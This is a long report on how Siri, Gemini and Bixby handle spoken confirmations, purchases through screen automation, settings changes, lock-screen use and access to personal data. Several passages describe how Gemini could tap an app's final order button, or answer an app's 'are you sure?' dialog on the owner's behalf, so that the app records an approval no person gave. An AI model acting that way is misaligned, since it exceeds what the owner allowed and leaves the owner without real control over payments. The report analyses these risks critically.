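Suppose an iPhone owner is wearing AirPods, with the locked phone in a bag, when Siri announces a message from Sam. The owner says, "Tell him I'll meet him there." Apple's *Announce Notifications with Siri on AirPods or Beats* explains that Siri reads the reply back and asks whether to send it. On some models the owner can also respond by nodding or shaking their head. The confirmation works fairly well here because the reply goes to an existing conversation, so the owner doesn't need to see Sam's number unless the first message came from someone posing as Sam.

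A new message is harder to confirm. If the owner says, "Text Sam that the spare key is under the blue pot," Siri has to choose which Sam, which number and which app, and the owner can't see these choices. Apple says that Siri repeats the message, but does not say whether it also speaks the recipient's name. Even if it does, the owner can't tell from hearing "Sam" whether Siri picked the wrong Sam or an old number for the right one. The owner could also miss a recipient changed by an attacker.

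A spoken confirmation lets the owner catch a wrong time, a missing "not" or a sentence that the model has made too blunt. It also shows that someone wearing the earphones agreed. It is much less likely to catch mistakes that sound like the intended words, since Siri would read "Shaun" and "Sean" identically, and "fifteen" can sound like "fifty" beside a busy road. The owner also cannot check the contents of attachments by ear. MacRumors gives "Send all the photos from today to Eric" as an example of a Siri AI request. The owner could hear how many photos would be sent, but not that one shows a bank statement.

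Apple told developers to write full spoken responses that make sense without visuals, for devices such as AirPods. But that advice covered responses given after an action has finished, when a message to the wrong person would already have been sent.

Reading out the whole number would add little, because few people know their friends' numbers by heart. A better prompt would include details that distinguish the recipient, such as "Sam Carter, on WhatsApp, who you last wrote to yesterday". Because this takes longer to hear, an assistant could use it only when two contacts' names sound alike or the number is new. If the owner has never written to a number before, the assistant could hold the message until the owner can look at the screen. Bixby already does this for every text by requiring a tap, whereas Siri's spoken prompt lets the owner send to a new number without looking.

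## Buying and booking

When Gemini orders something by working through an app's screen, it finds the items and fills the cart, but Google wants the owner to make the last tap and pay. Bixby similarly leaves the owner to tap Send on a text.

Gemini's screen automation started in March 2026 with six apps for rides, meals and coffee. In July, Google announced that it had grown to more than 40 apps and that Gemini could now help with shopping, dinner reservations, travel and event tickets (Shroff, 2026, *3 Google updates from Galaxy Unpacked 2026*). In November, Siddiqui found 114 apps on a list that Google sends to phones with the stable release of Android 17, plus 20 test entries on a preview version (2026, *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*). Google also opened the beta to owners of recent Pixel and Galaxy phones in the UK, India and Japan (Rijo, 2026, *Google's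 Gemini can now use food and ride apps*).

### One dinner order, start to finish

In *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*, Johnson (2026) describes testing the feature for The Verge in March on a Pixel 10 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra. She asked Gemini to order a chicken teriyaki combo plate through Uber Eats.

The first time an assistant tries to work in a particular app, Android shows a dialog asking the owner to allow it. Gemini then opens the app on the virtual phone, where the owner can watch or ignore it. Google's developer guide *Android Computer Control* describes a loop in which the assistant captures a picture of the app's screen, works out what to do, sends the app a simulated tap, swipe or typed text, and then repeats the process with the new screen. Because the assistant works in the owner's installed copy of the app, it can use what is already there, such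 as a signed-in account, a saved address or past orders.

The restaurant sold its teriyaki in half portions, so Gemini added two. It then had trouble finding a side of greens that was clearly visible on the menu. After a couple of mistakes, it worked out the order without help. The whole process took about nine minutes.

Gemini stops at checkout and alerts the owner. 9to5Google's *Gemini can now order your lunch as Android app control rolls out* describes an order for a chicken sandwich from Popeyes. Gemini skipped the pages offering extras, and the phone vibrated strongly when the order was ready to check. Skipping an offer of extra fries saves time, but in another app the skipped page might include a choice the owner cares about, such as how spicy the food should be.

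The owner then reviews the order and pays. Johnson had to make very few adjustments, and in five days Gemini never completed an order for her. When a task failed, it usually did so in the first minute or two, because the app needed something from her. In one case the app needed permission to use her location, and in another it still had a delivery address in Nevada, where she had last used it. Gemini explained failures poorly, so she had to find the problem herself before restarting.

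Reviewers had a similar experience in November. Siddiqui asked for a meal from Zomato, an Indian delivery service, on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Gemini got past a screen about dark mode, found the dish, chose the right portion and left the payment to him. A free dessert also ended up in the cart, and Siddiqui does not say whether Gemini or Zomato added it. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had Gemini compare Uber prices for a trip to the airport, add groceries to a cart and repeat a coffee order from a few weeks earlier. The groceries and the coffee took some back-and-forth, and Gemini again left the payment to the phone's owner.

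None of these reviewers reported a purchase they had not approved, but they tried only a few tasks in well-known apps, and Johnson and Singh were both curious enough to watch Gemini work. Even 20 orders in a row without a fault would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of about one in seven. A fault that occurred once in a thousand orders would almost certainly not appear in a test this small, but it would affect many people once millions were using the feature.

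### Why the owner has to pay

In phone apps, Google lists finalising the transaction among the steps for the owner to do, though a yes-or-no confirmation would often be enough to finish an order. Google uses such a confirmation in Gemini Agent, a separate feature that works in a web browser. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, Gemini is designed to ask for confirmation before making a purchase there, and may ask the user to take control to enter passwords or payment details. By that description, Gemini can press the shop's button itself once the user has said yes.

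Google tells owners to enter card details themselves, probably because Gemini works from pictures of the screen. 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* reported that Google uses the cloud to process what happens on the virtual screen. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* (2026) found a notice in a test version of the Google app saying that trained reviewers look at screenshots if the owner has left the Keep Activity setting on. A card number that Gemini typed in would probably appear in those screenshots. Google does not say whether Gemini goes on capturing the screen while owners type the number themselves.

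The bank may also require proof that the owner is present. EU law requires banks and card issuers to apply strong customer authentication to most payments that customers start online. The customer must give two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a passcode, something they have, such as their phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the EU's technical standards also require dynamic linking, which means the bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the approval is valid only for that amount and that payee. The UK kept these rules in its own law when it left the EU, so they apply in one of the countries that gained screen automation in November. India's central bank has also long required a second proof for online payments with Indian cards. The United States, where screen automation began, has no general rule of this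 kind.

Gemini can tap a button but can't supply a fingerprint. A code sent by text message is weaker protection than a fingerprint, because it arrives on the phone Gemini is operating, and Gemini can read messages in notifications if the owner has connected Device assistance.

Strong authentication also leaves two gaps at the checkout. First, banks may skip it for payments they judge to be low-risk, payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted, and many payments under €30, which includes a lot of takeaway dinners. Second, the approval covers only the amount and the payee. If Johnson's dinner had gone to Nevada, a bank's prompt would have shown the same restaurant app and much the same total. The owner can catch a wrong address or a missing side dish only on the app's own checkout page, and they are more likely to look at that page if they have to go there to pay.

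### Who is responsible for a mistaken order

Google's strongest promise about purchases is on a Google Store page, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, where Google says that Gemini "never spends your money or finalizes a booking" until the owner has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. This promise goes further than Google's security post and conflicts with its help page, where Google warns of unapproved purchases and makes the user responsible for them.

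Someone who buys a Pixel because of the promise on the Store page will find the exception only if they read the help page. They may also see a warning the first time they use the feature. The notice in the test version included the words "You're responsible for what it does on your behalf", though Google may have changed the wording before release.

The help page doesn't offer a refund for Gemini's mistakes, so the owner would have to turn to the shop or the bank.

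Customers in the EU and the UK can usually cancel an online purchase, such as a pair of shoes, within 14 days without giving a reason. This right doesn't cover taxi rides, food that spoils quickly, or hotel rooms, catering and leisure events booked for a particular date. These exceptions cover most of what Google suggests people use screen automation for. An owner who ends up with too much food or a concert ticket for the wrong night therefore depends on the seller's goodwill.

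The bank's duty to refund a payment depends on whether the customer authorised it. If Gemini puts four pizzas in the cart and the customer pays without looking, the customer has authorised the payment, so the bank has no reason to refund it. The case is harder if Gemini presses the order button without handing control back. Under EU and UK rules, the bank must refund a payment the customer did not authorise, and if the customer denies authorising it, a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove otherwise. The bank could reply that the customer had allowed Gemini to work in the app and had asked it to order dinner.

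US law caps what a credit card holder can owe for unauthorised use at $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. An owner who told Gemini to order a pizza, and then ate it, would have a weak claim on both counts. Lawmakers wrote these rules with thieves and careless relatives in mind, and it is not obvious how a court would apply them to a phone assistant. Google's statement that the user is responsible applies at most between Google and the user, and can't take away the customer's legal rights against the bank.

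Better records might help to settle such disputes. Google has developed an Agent Payments Protocol, which records what information each party had when an AI system made a purchase. But Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that the protocol does not help when the system buys something its owner did not approve. It is also unclear whether an order made through screen automation would produce such records, since Gemini then operates an app whose developers may have made no changes to it.

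### An order button with no second screen

Some apps store the customer's card and charge it as soon as the customer presses a button. This suits a person in a hurry, but it leaves Gemini only one chance to stop, before it presses that button.

A ride app might show a map, a price and a button marked "Confirm pick-up", which could either set the meeting point or order the car. Gemini has to work out which from a picture of the screen before it taps. If it correctly judges that the button orders the car, it hands control back and the owner presses the button. If it mistakes the button for a step before checkout, it orders the car before the owner can confirm, and the owner would learn about it from a notification.

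Google's developer guide suggests that Android would not prevent this. It says that the assistant "can hand over control" and gives confirming a transaction as an example of when this is useful. It describes no Android rule that blocks a simulated tap on a payment button, and no way for the ride company to mark the button as one that only a person should press. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" if they declare app actions, but that the assistant is in control with screen automation.

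Siddiqui found that each entry in the app list pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, a digital proof of who made it, so a fake copy of a shopping app would not qualify. The list has only 114 apps, which is short enough for Google to record which button places an order in each one and have ordinary code block Gemini from tapping it. This protection would be deterministic, but Google would have to update it whenever an app changed its design. Google has not said whether it does anything like this.

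Consumer law in the EU and the UK helps Gemini somewhat, because shops must label the final button to make clear that pressing it means having to pay. A model can recognise a button that says "Pay now" much more easily than one that says "Continue". The rule is meant to protect people from hidden charges and was not written with assistants in mind.

An owner worried about this can remove the stored card from the app, or choose a payment method that asks for a fingerprint each time. Either choice forces a stop at payment even if Gemini fails to recognise the button, but also makes the app slower to use by hand.

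### An "are you sure?" that Gemini can answer

Many apps show their own warning before an important action. A food app might show "This restaurant is 12 km from your address. Order anyway?" or "You already placed this order today. Order again?" The designers meant these questions for the customer, but during screen automation they appear on the virtual phone, where Gemini can tap "Yes" like any other button.

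If Gemini taps an app's confirmation button, the app records a confirmation that no person gave. The phone's owner may never learn about the prompt, because the checkout page need not repeat it. The app's developer may not know that Gemini responded to it, because Google's developer guide describes no signal that identifies an assistant's taps.

Handing control back to the user at every dialog would make the feature useless. When Siddiqui used Gemini to look for a restaurant, it first had to get past a screen about dark mode, and he would hardly have wanted a notification about that. Gemini has to read each dialog to judge whether it needs the user's attention, and a model that has learned to dismiss pop-ups could also dismiss a useful warning. Google mentions "contents that require acknowledgements" in its guide as another case for handing control to the user, but it leaves the decision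 to the assistant.

Johnson's test is somewhat reassuring because her tasks stopped when an app requested permission to use her location, and Gemini did not grant it for her. But Android's location requests look the same in every app, while shops write their own warnings.

The problem is greater for an early warning, such as one saying that a restaurant will replace missing items without asking, than for one that appears just before payment, after Gemini has handed control back and the owner can see it. An app maker who wants customers to see an early warning could repeat it on the checkout page. The app could also require a fingerprint, although that would be a lot to ask for a question about missing items.

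### Buying through Siri and Bixby

Siri AI can't yet order from most shops, because the app actions for ordering are still in Apple's developer preview. For now, it can open a shop's app, but the owner has to place the order.

Once those actions arrive, the shop's own code will place the order. If the shop has a stored card, and neither Apple's risk evaluation nor the developer's code triggers a confirmation, a single spoken request could charge it. This resembles the ride app with one button, except that the action would be identifiable to Siri as an order function.

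Apple Pay would add a stronger check where a shop accepts it. Its payment sheet shows the seller and the total, and the owner approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a passcode. On an iPhone with Face ID, the owner also double-clicks the side button, which an assistant cannot do. The sheet may not list the items in the cart, so the owner would still need to see the order elsewhere.

On Galaxy phones, Gemini handles shopping. Tom's Guide's *I just asked Gemini on the Galaxy S26 to order Dunkin' Donuts* describes screen automation as the successor to Cross App Actions, a Galaxy S25 feature that could add an appointment to a calendar but worked mostly with the phone's built-in apps. Samsung's own part in a purchase is mainly Samsung Wallet. If the shop accepts it, Samsung Wallet asks for a fingerprint or PIN before it pays, whichever assistant filled the cart.

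Google has opened the Android system behind screen automation to any assistant that a phone's manufacturer preinstalls, so Samsung could let Bixby operate shopping apps in the same way. Android would still ask the owner to allow each app, but Samsung would have to decide when Bixby should stop and let the owner pay.

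## Changing settings, deleting data and acting on a locked phone

When an assistant changes a phone's settings or files, no outside party such as a shop or bank checks the request first. If Gemini silences the wrong alarm or Siri deletes the wrong photo, the harm depends on what the owner can recover.

| Action | What reversing it restores | What the makers have described |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the brightness | Everything, within seconds | Gemini: a spoken command, with no confirmation described. Bixby: changes a related setting at once in Samsung's example |
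| Turning on Do Not Disturb | The setting, but not a call missed in the meantime | Not among Google's examples |
| Sharing a location | The setting, but not what the other person has already seen | Not among Google's examples |
| Deleting a photo | The photo, if the app keeps deleted items for a while | Siri: may ask first, and Apple advises developers to require an unlocked phone |
| Changing a website password | Nothing, as the owner has to set another password | Apple: one approval for several accounts, in a feature not yet released |

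### Gemini's device controls

Gemini changes phone settings through Utilities, a Connected App that works automatically on Android unless the owner disconnects it. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* gives sample requests for lowering the brightness, setting the volume and turning on the flashlight or battery saver. It describes no confirmation for any of them, and the owner could undo most of these changes in less time than it would take to answer a prompt. The list also includes "Power off device", where a prompt would be easier to justify because Gemini can't turn the phone back on.

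Gemini can also delete alarms and timers. Google lists "Remove all my alarms" under disabling alarms, not deleting them, so the alarms presumably stay in the clock app and can be switched back on. That is a sensible reading of "remove", which is ambiguous, but an owner who meant only the weekend alarms may not notice the mistake until they oversleep on Monday.

Google's examples do not include Do Not Disturb or location sharing, though Gemini may handle them anyway. An owner can ask Gemini to open a settings menu by name and then change the setting by hand. For location sharing, this lets the owner see what the phone will share, and with whom, before sharing starts.

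### Bixby takes complaints as instructions

Samsung built the 2026 version of Bixby around settings. When it opened the beta program in February, it called Bixby a "conversational device agent", meaning that owners can describe what they want without knowing a setting's name, and Bixby finds the right one. 9to5Google thought device control was already what Bixby did best.

Bixby responds differently to complaints and questions. PhoneArena reported that if the owner says they don't want the brightness to change all the time, Bixby immediately turns off automatic adjustment. If the owner asks why the screen is always on inside their pocket, Bixby shows the switch for Accidental Touch Protection and leaves the owner to turn it on. Both examples come from Samsung, so they show how Bixby is meant to behave but not how often it picks the right setting.

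Showing the switch gives the owner a better chance to catch a misunderstanding, because the setting's name appears before anything changes. Acting at once relies on the owner noticing the result. That works for brightness, but a complaint such as "My screen hurts my eyes at night" could lead to a dimmer screen, warmer colours or a dark background. If Bixby picks one that the owner didn't want, the owner has to find a setting they never named. Bixby could name the setting it changed and offer to change it back, so the owner would need to respond only if something was wrong.

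Some settings also affect who can use the phone. Keep Screen on While Viewing, which Bixby turns on at once in Samsung's example, keeps the phone awake while someone looks at it. If the feature accepts any face, an unlocked phone would also stay awake for a person who had just picked it up from a café table. Asking before changes that weaken the phone's protection, while making changes to sound and appearance at once, would add few prompts.

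### Siri's new ways to remove data

Apple is giving Siri AI the ability to delete data in Apple's own apps. According to iLounge's *Beta for iOS 27.3 Released*, Siri will be able to delete items that have gone unused for a while, clear Safari's browsing history and unsubscribe from mailing lists. Apple had not yet released these features to the public around the start of December, when it issued a third beta, according to Multiplayer.it's *Disponibile la beta 3 di iOS 27.3*.

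When an owner asks Siri to delete "whatever I haven't used" rather than one particular photo, Siri has to work out which items fit the description. A yes-or-no prompt would help only if the owner could see those items, since a tax return and an old boarding pass may have gone unopened for equally long. Appleosophy's *Here’s everything that’s new in iOS 27.3 beta 1* (2026) quotes Apple's notice to developers, which uses the less risky example of archiving files that nobody has opened in over a year. Archiving keeps the files, so the owner could still get back a tax return included by mistake.

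Apple's engineers said in June that deleting a photo risks data loss, "especially if there is no undo capability". But Siri's risk rating comes from the schema. An app that keeps deleted photos for a month and one that erases them immediately would apparently get the same rating if they adopt the same schema, unless the system state accounts for the difference.

### The feature that changes weak passwords

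Apple's Passwords app already warns the owner about weak or leaked passwords. In June, Apple (2026) said that the app would also be able to fix them "with just a tap". Using Apple Intelligence and Safari, it would sign in to another company's website and replace the old password with a strong one. Apple limited the feature to "eligible accounts" and did not say which websites would qualify.

Apple had been cautious about such software. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, had recently called consumer AI agents exciting experiments that were still "very early", according to heise online's *Apple's Passwords App Becomes Agentic*.

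In practice, the test version asked for more than one tap. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27's new AI feature will automatically fix your weak passwords* describes these steps:

1. The owner opens the Passwords app and proves their identity with Face ID or Touch ID.
2. Under Security, a box shows how many passwords are weak. The owner taps Get Started and then Continue.
3. The owner taps Fix Passwords.
4. The owner taps Allow, which gives the app temporary access to verification codes that arrive on the phone.

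The app then works in the background. It shows its progress as a Live Activity, a status display on the lock screen and at the top of the screen, according to MacRumors' *Apple Passwords Can Now Automatically Fix Weak and Compromised Passwords* (2026). A picture in Apple's announcement shows the app working through several accounts.

This sequence contains authentication, a confirmation and a temporary permission. The confirmation is probably the weakest of the three, because the owner sees the number of accounts and approves them all at once. The batch might include a forgotten forum, the account they use to pay rent and a streaming service shared with relatives. Tom's Guide does not describe a step for leaving accounts out.

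The permission to read codes also changes what those codes prove. A website sends a code to check that the person who knows the password also has the phone. Because the app supplies both the password and the code, they show only that the request came from the owner's phone. The face scan at the start is the only check on who is holding it.

The process could also lock the owner out if the website accepts a new password but the app doesn't save it. The iPhone's password history would help if the website had kept the old password, but not if the new one was lost.

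Apple has not released the password feature. It disappeared in the fifth test version of iOS 27, and before the September launch Apple changed its website to promise it in a "future software update", according to TecnoAndroid's *iOS 27, due funzioni rinviate* (2026). Apple gave no reason. *Apple stelt handige Wachtwoorden-functie van iOS 27 uit* reports that the Dutch site iCulture tried the feature during testing and found that it too often did not work well enough. Suggestions in Messages, which Apple delayed at the same time, arrived with iOS 27.2, according to Gulf News' *iOS 27.2 is here*. That update did not include the password feature, and neither Appleosophy nor iLounge lists it among the additions in the first test version of iOS 27.3.

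For now, Apple's user guide for iOS 27 tells owners to change passwords themselves. They copy the old password, tap Change Password and set a new one on the website or in the app, where the iPhone can often suggest a strong password.

### "Did you mean it?" and "Are you the owner?"

In the Passwords app, the face scan checks that the person is the owner, and the Fix Passwords button confirms that they want the change. The two steps guard against different problems. A thief who asks Siri to delete an album will confirm the request, so only authentication can stop them. If the owner is holding the unlocked phone and Siri mishears, authentication won't prevent the mistake, but a confirmation might.

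Apple handles the ownership question by attaching an authentication policy to each app action. Apple engineers explained that the policy is needed because Siri works from the lock screen. This helps with quick tasks or when the owner's hands are full, but it also lets anyone holding a locked phone try to run an app's functions.

Developers set the policy themselves for actions they design from scratch. In Loose Leaf, the engineers' invented tea app, one line of code stops the delete function from running on a locked phone. If an action adopts a schema, Apple supplies a default policy based on how sensitive the schema and its data are. Developers can replace the default with a stricter policy. If they try a weaker one, the app fails to build, and Apple's programming tools display an error that gives the minimum allowed.

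A policy that is too weak therefore never reaches a phone, at least for schema actions. The protection is deterministic, since no input to the model can change the policy. It is also easier to inspect than Siri's risk ratings, because any developer can find a schema's minimum by setting a weaker policy and reading the error message. The engineers did not list the defaults, and only assumed for their example that the photo deletion schema requires an unlocked phone.

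The engineers described no such minimum for actions without a schema, which leaves those to each developer's judgment. There will soon be more of these actions, because Apple's preview for developers lets Siri AI carry out "any custom action you've built", including placing an order. A developer who forgets about the lock screen could let anyone who picks up the phone place that order.

The policy also treats an unlocked phone as sufficient proof, so a colleague who borrows one to look at a map would pass the check for every action that requires only unlocking.

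### What a locked phone will still do

Google leaves much of the lock-screen decision to the owner. Its settings, described in Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* and in its Utilities guide, work in layers:

| What the owner turns on | What Gemini can then do on a locked phone |
|---|---|
| Use Gemini without unlocking | Answer general questions, give directions, set timers, create reminders and events, control most smart-home devices |
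| Calls and messages without unlocking, a separate switch | Call people and send texts |
| Both switches, plus the phone's Sensitive notifications setting | Read out messages in notifications and reply to them |

Some requests still need an unlocked phone, and Google gives reading the calendar as an example. Gemini can create an event while the phone is locked, so a stranger may be able to add an entry to a calendar they can't read. Keeping the calendar's contents private matters more than blocking new entries, but Gemini may read the stranger's entry later, when the owner asks about the week.

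Because calls and messages have a separate switch, an owner can get the weather from a locked phone without letting other people use it to call or message. The owner must also have connected the calling and messaging apps, according to Hector's *Google Gemini update makes the AI much more useful*. The first switch is less clearly a choice, because some owners had agreed to a more limited assistant. According to PhoneArena's *Gemini extensions are now accessible from your phone’s lock screen*, when Google extended Gemini's lock-screen abilities to its connected services, it turned the new abilities on by default for people who already used Gemini or the older Google Assistant on the lock screen.

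Bixby also has a setting for use on a locked phone, but its limits are harder to determine from outside the company. In Samsung's examples of the new settings control, the owner is already using the phone. The examples don't show whether Bixby would act on a complaint spoken to a locked phone, or whether it would refuse to change some settings. Galaxy phones have both assistants, so an owner who blocks Gemini on the lock screen has to check Bixby as well.

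### A stranger and a driver

Suppose someone finds a locked Android phone on a train. If the owner has turned on both of Gemini's switches, the finder can ask it to call the owner's sister, which may help return the phone. The finder could also have Gemini text her that the owner has lost their bank card and needs money, and may not need her name, because Gemini can look up saved relationships. Asking for confirmation would not prevent this, because the finder would be the one answering. Recognising the owner's voice would not fully prevent it either, because Gemini can also be started by touch.

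If only the first switch is on, the finder can't send the text. They could still add events or turn up a thermostat, which is a nuisance but unlikely to cost the owner money. On an iPhone, the result would depend on each action's policy. Loose Leaf's photos would be safe, but data in an app whose developers never considered the lock screen might not be.

Suppose the owner is driving, with the locked phone in a bag. Directions work, but calls and texts work only if the owner turned on the second switch, the one that helped the stranger. Gemini won't read out the time of the next appointment until the driver unlocks the phone. A driver who wants the answer may pick up the phone and type the passcode, which is more dangerous than hearing the appointment. Bixby may be no better for texts if it still waits for a tap on Send.

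Gemini treats the two cases alike because its switches apply in the same way on a train and in the owner's car. Android's Extend Unlock can partly distinguish them by keeping a phone unlocked while it is connected to a trusted device, such as the car's Bluetooth system. But this also gives a passenger access to the whole phone. A narrower rule could let the assistant read out the next appointment when the phone is connected to the owner's car, while keeping the phone locked.

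An assistant could also accept a request on a locked phone and carry it out once the owner unlocks it. This would suit deletion, which people rarely need to do while driving, but it would not help a driver who needs to know where the next meeting is.

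## What personal data an assistant can reach

Locking a phone limits who can give the assistant orders. Separately, the amount of data the assistant can read determines how much a careless reply or a misdirected message could reveal. Owners need to know which data each maker's assistant can read, where the company processes it, and how to limit or withdraw that access. A company may do well on one of these points and poorly on another. Apple lets Siri AI search years of messages but promises to keep none of the data sent to its servers. Google gives Gemini less access to WhatsApp chats but can keep parts of a Gemini conversation for years.

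### Gemini's two kinds of access

The screen-automation permission lets Gemini "read and interact with other apps' screen content", in Google's words. The owner's setting controls whether Gemini may start a task but does not limit what Gemini sees once inside an app. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it say that the screenshots Gemini takes as it works can include any information visible in the app.

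Gemini can operate only the apps on a list that Google, not the phone's owner, controls. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini su Android, una lista nascosta svela 114 app compatibili*, Gemini refused to work in Swiggy, an Indian delivery service missing from the list, but could use its rival Zomato. Google can change the list from its servers, and Siddiqui saw it grow from 106 apps to 114 in two days. For an owner who chose "Always allow" in March, when the list had six apps, that permission is now much broader. The main check on this growth is the dialog Android shows the first time Gemini uses each app.

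Owners grant access through Connected Apps separately. Connecting Google Workspace lets Gemini look things up in the owner's email and files. Gemini can also send the connected service details from the chat, the owner's location and the phone's settings. Turning off screen automation leaves these connections in place. Disconnecting WhatsApp should not let screen automation operate it, because Google blocks screen automation in apps available as Connected Apps.

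Disconnecting an app from Gemini stops new access, but whatever Gemini has already saved stays in the owner's Gemini activity. Deleting that activity does not delete data that other services received. If the owner deletes an email in Gmail, Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion.

It can be hard to withdraw an assistant's access to a single kind of data, such as location. A phone's owner can deny precise location to the Google app, which runs Gemini on Android, but Google says Gemini may still receive it from another Google service, such as Google Maps.

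The same document describes a third control, which sets how often Gemini asks before taking actions. The choices are "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". Google does not say there whether these choices cover an ordinary text sent through Google Messages or WhatsApp.

### Turning off history does not turn off access

In June 2025 Google emailed Android users to say that from 7 July Gemini would help with Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities whether or not they had turned on Gemini Apps Activity, a setting now named Keep Activity. Many people took this to mean that Gemini would start reading their chats.

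The change affected the activity setting rather than expanding Gemini's reach in that way. Google (2024) had already listed call and message logs, contacts and screen content among the data Gemini used as the phone's assistant, and according to Google's help page on messaging, Gemini still cannot read WhatsApp histories. Before the change, turning off the activity setting also disabled these connections. Afterwards, they worked whether the setting was on or off, unless the owner disconnected them separately.

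A good argument for the change is that people can now send a text by voice without letting Google train its models on the request. But anyone who had used the activity setting as a general privacy control now has to find a second setting.

The two settings are still linked. When Keep Activity is off, Gemini can't use Workspace, but Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Device assistance still work. Turning it back on restores every earlier connection, so an owner who does so only to save a chat about a recipe also gives Gemini access to their mailbox again.

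Keep Activity has had more effect on what happens to the data afterwards. With the setting on, Google keeps chats for 18 months unless the owner picks another period, and uses them to improve its models. Human reviewers read some of them. Google detaches reviewed chats from the owner's account, so the owner cannot delete them, and keeps them for up to three years. With the setting off, Google kept new chats for 72 hours and did not train on them unless the owner sent feedback, though reviewers could still read some for safety reasons.

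In November, Google's *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app* announced that owners would be able to keep their chat history while opting out of training. Until then, opting out had meant giving up chat history. Under the same update, even if an owner turns the new History setting off, Google will keep future chats for around two months, about 20 times as long as before. Google says the longer period helps make Gemini safer.

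The update was due to reach users over the following weeks, so some phones may still have had the old setting in December. Keep Activity decided whether reviewers saw screenshots from screen automation, and it is unclear which of the new settings will do so.

### Whether Google kept its promises

In its May security post, Google promised owners more detailed control over what Gemini can reach.

Google promised that connecting Gemini to Autofill, the Android tool that fills in forms, would be "strictly opt-in" and that owners could turn the connection off again. According to BGR's *Gemini Wants To Take Over Your Android Phone*, the improved tool can draw on the owner's photos and email, but needs explicit permission first. The permission matters because a form usually goes to someone else. A passport number in an old photo could end up in a hotel's booking system, possibly months after the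 owner agreed to the connection. BGR described Google's design before the feature's release, so its account doesn't show whether the feature works as designed.

Google promised switches for individual apps later in the year. These would let someone give an assistant access to a grocery app but not a work chat, and check both choices in one place. At the end of August, Mehta (2026, *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision with new dashboard*) found a page named "Agents" among the privacy controls of a test version of Android. Its description mentioned agents that can access information or act within apps, but the page was empty.

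The finished version reached Pixel phones from 10 November. ENTER.CO's *Android 17 mejora la seguridad y estos son los Pixel compatibles* lists the features that Google highlighted on 1 December, including protection against attacks over USB and a way to stop the phone rejoining unsafe Wi-Fi networks. Neither that list nor the one in GoogleWatchBlog's *Android Update* (2026) includes switches for individual apps. Google may have added the switches without advertising them, and the year was not over, but on this evidence it had not kept its promise by early December.

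Third, Google promised that Android's Privacy Dashboard would show which assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used. It said this would come "soon". Mehta reported in August that the feature had not been released, and neither December list includes it.

The existing dashboard shows which apps used the camera, microphone or location over the past day, and when, according to BGR's *These Built-In Android Features Show Every Privacy Permission You've Ever Granted*. An owner could see there that the Google app used the microphone at 9:05, but not that Gemini then spent four minutes in a shopping app. The promised history would show that, but only for a day, so someone who notices a strange order on Sunday could not look back to Friday. It would also name the apps without showing what the assistant read in them.

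Google has been stricter about which assistants can call other apps' functions. Android has a special permission for this, reserved for approved assistants and in practice for Google's own software, according to TecnoAndroid's *Android ha già una gabbia per gli agenti AI, ma è vuota*. In mid-September, phone owners had no screen where they could see or change which apps held the permission.

### Where Google processes the data

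Google protects some assistant features much more closely than others. For Magic Cue, which offers suggestions based on what the owner is doing, it uses Private Compute Core, a walled-off part of Android on the phone, and Private AI Compute, a sealed environment on its servers. Google also uses Private AI Compute for an optional scam check for text messages. Google says nobody else, including Google itself, can see the messages there, according to Engadget's *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*.

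Screen automation does not come with the promise that nobody at Google can see the data, and Google has reviewers look at the screenshots. An owner who has read about Private AI Compute might reasonably but wrongly assume that it covers everything Gemini does on the phone.

Google says key parts of its AI security architecture are open source and "binary transparent", meaning outsiders can compare the software in use with a public record of releases. It adds that outside experts have audited these parts, but its post doesn't say which parts they are. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed Private AI Compute for Google in 2025. It found a few flaws and concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of users' data being exposed, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. An audit can show how hard it would be for one employee to look at the data, but it can't stop the company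 as a whole from doing so.

### What Siri AI can read on an iPhone

Siri AI can access more personal data than Gemini's messaging connections can. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a demonstration in which a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's old messages, put together a menu and drafted an invitation for a group chat. Siri can also access mail, photos and the calendar.

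Much of this works through Spotlight, the phone's search system. Spotlight keeps what Apple calls a semantic index, which can match items by meaning as well as by exact words. Developers outside Apple can add items from their apps, such as notes or bookings, by describing them in a standard form that Apple calls entities. They can also label what is on the screen, so that Siri can identify what "this" refers to when the owner says "send this to Mum". Siri can search little in an app that adds nothing to the index, so developers decide much of what it can reach.

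The phone's owner can adjust some of this access. iOS has long had switches for each app that control whether Siri may learn from it and whether its content appears in searches. It is less clear whether turning them off also keeps that content out of Siri AI's answers.

The iPhone processes simpler requests itself and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed for this purpose. Apple engineers described its protections to developers in June in the *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026). The servers use the data only to answer the request, then delete it, and each server wipes its storage whenever it restarts. Apple can't single out one user's requests, so an insider could not steer a politician's questions to a server that had been tampered with.

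Many companies make similar promises about their servers. Apple adds a way to check them:

1. Apple publishes the software that the servers run. Anyone can download it and run it on a Mac, and Apple pays rewards for security flaws that researchers report.
2. Each server produces an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running.
3. The iPhone checks the attestation and refuses to send data if the software is not what it should be.

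The third step is a deterministic protection that prevents Apple from showing researchers one program while running another. Users still have to trust the system to some extent, because researchers can miss flaws in published code and the attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it.

### Google's role in Siri

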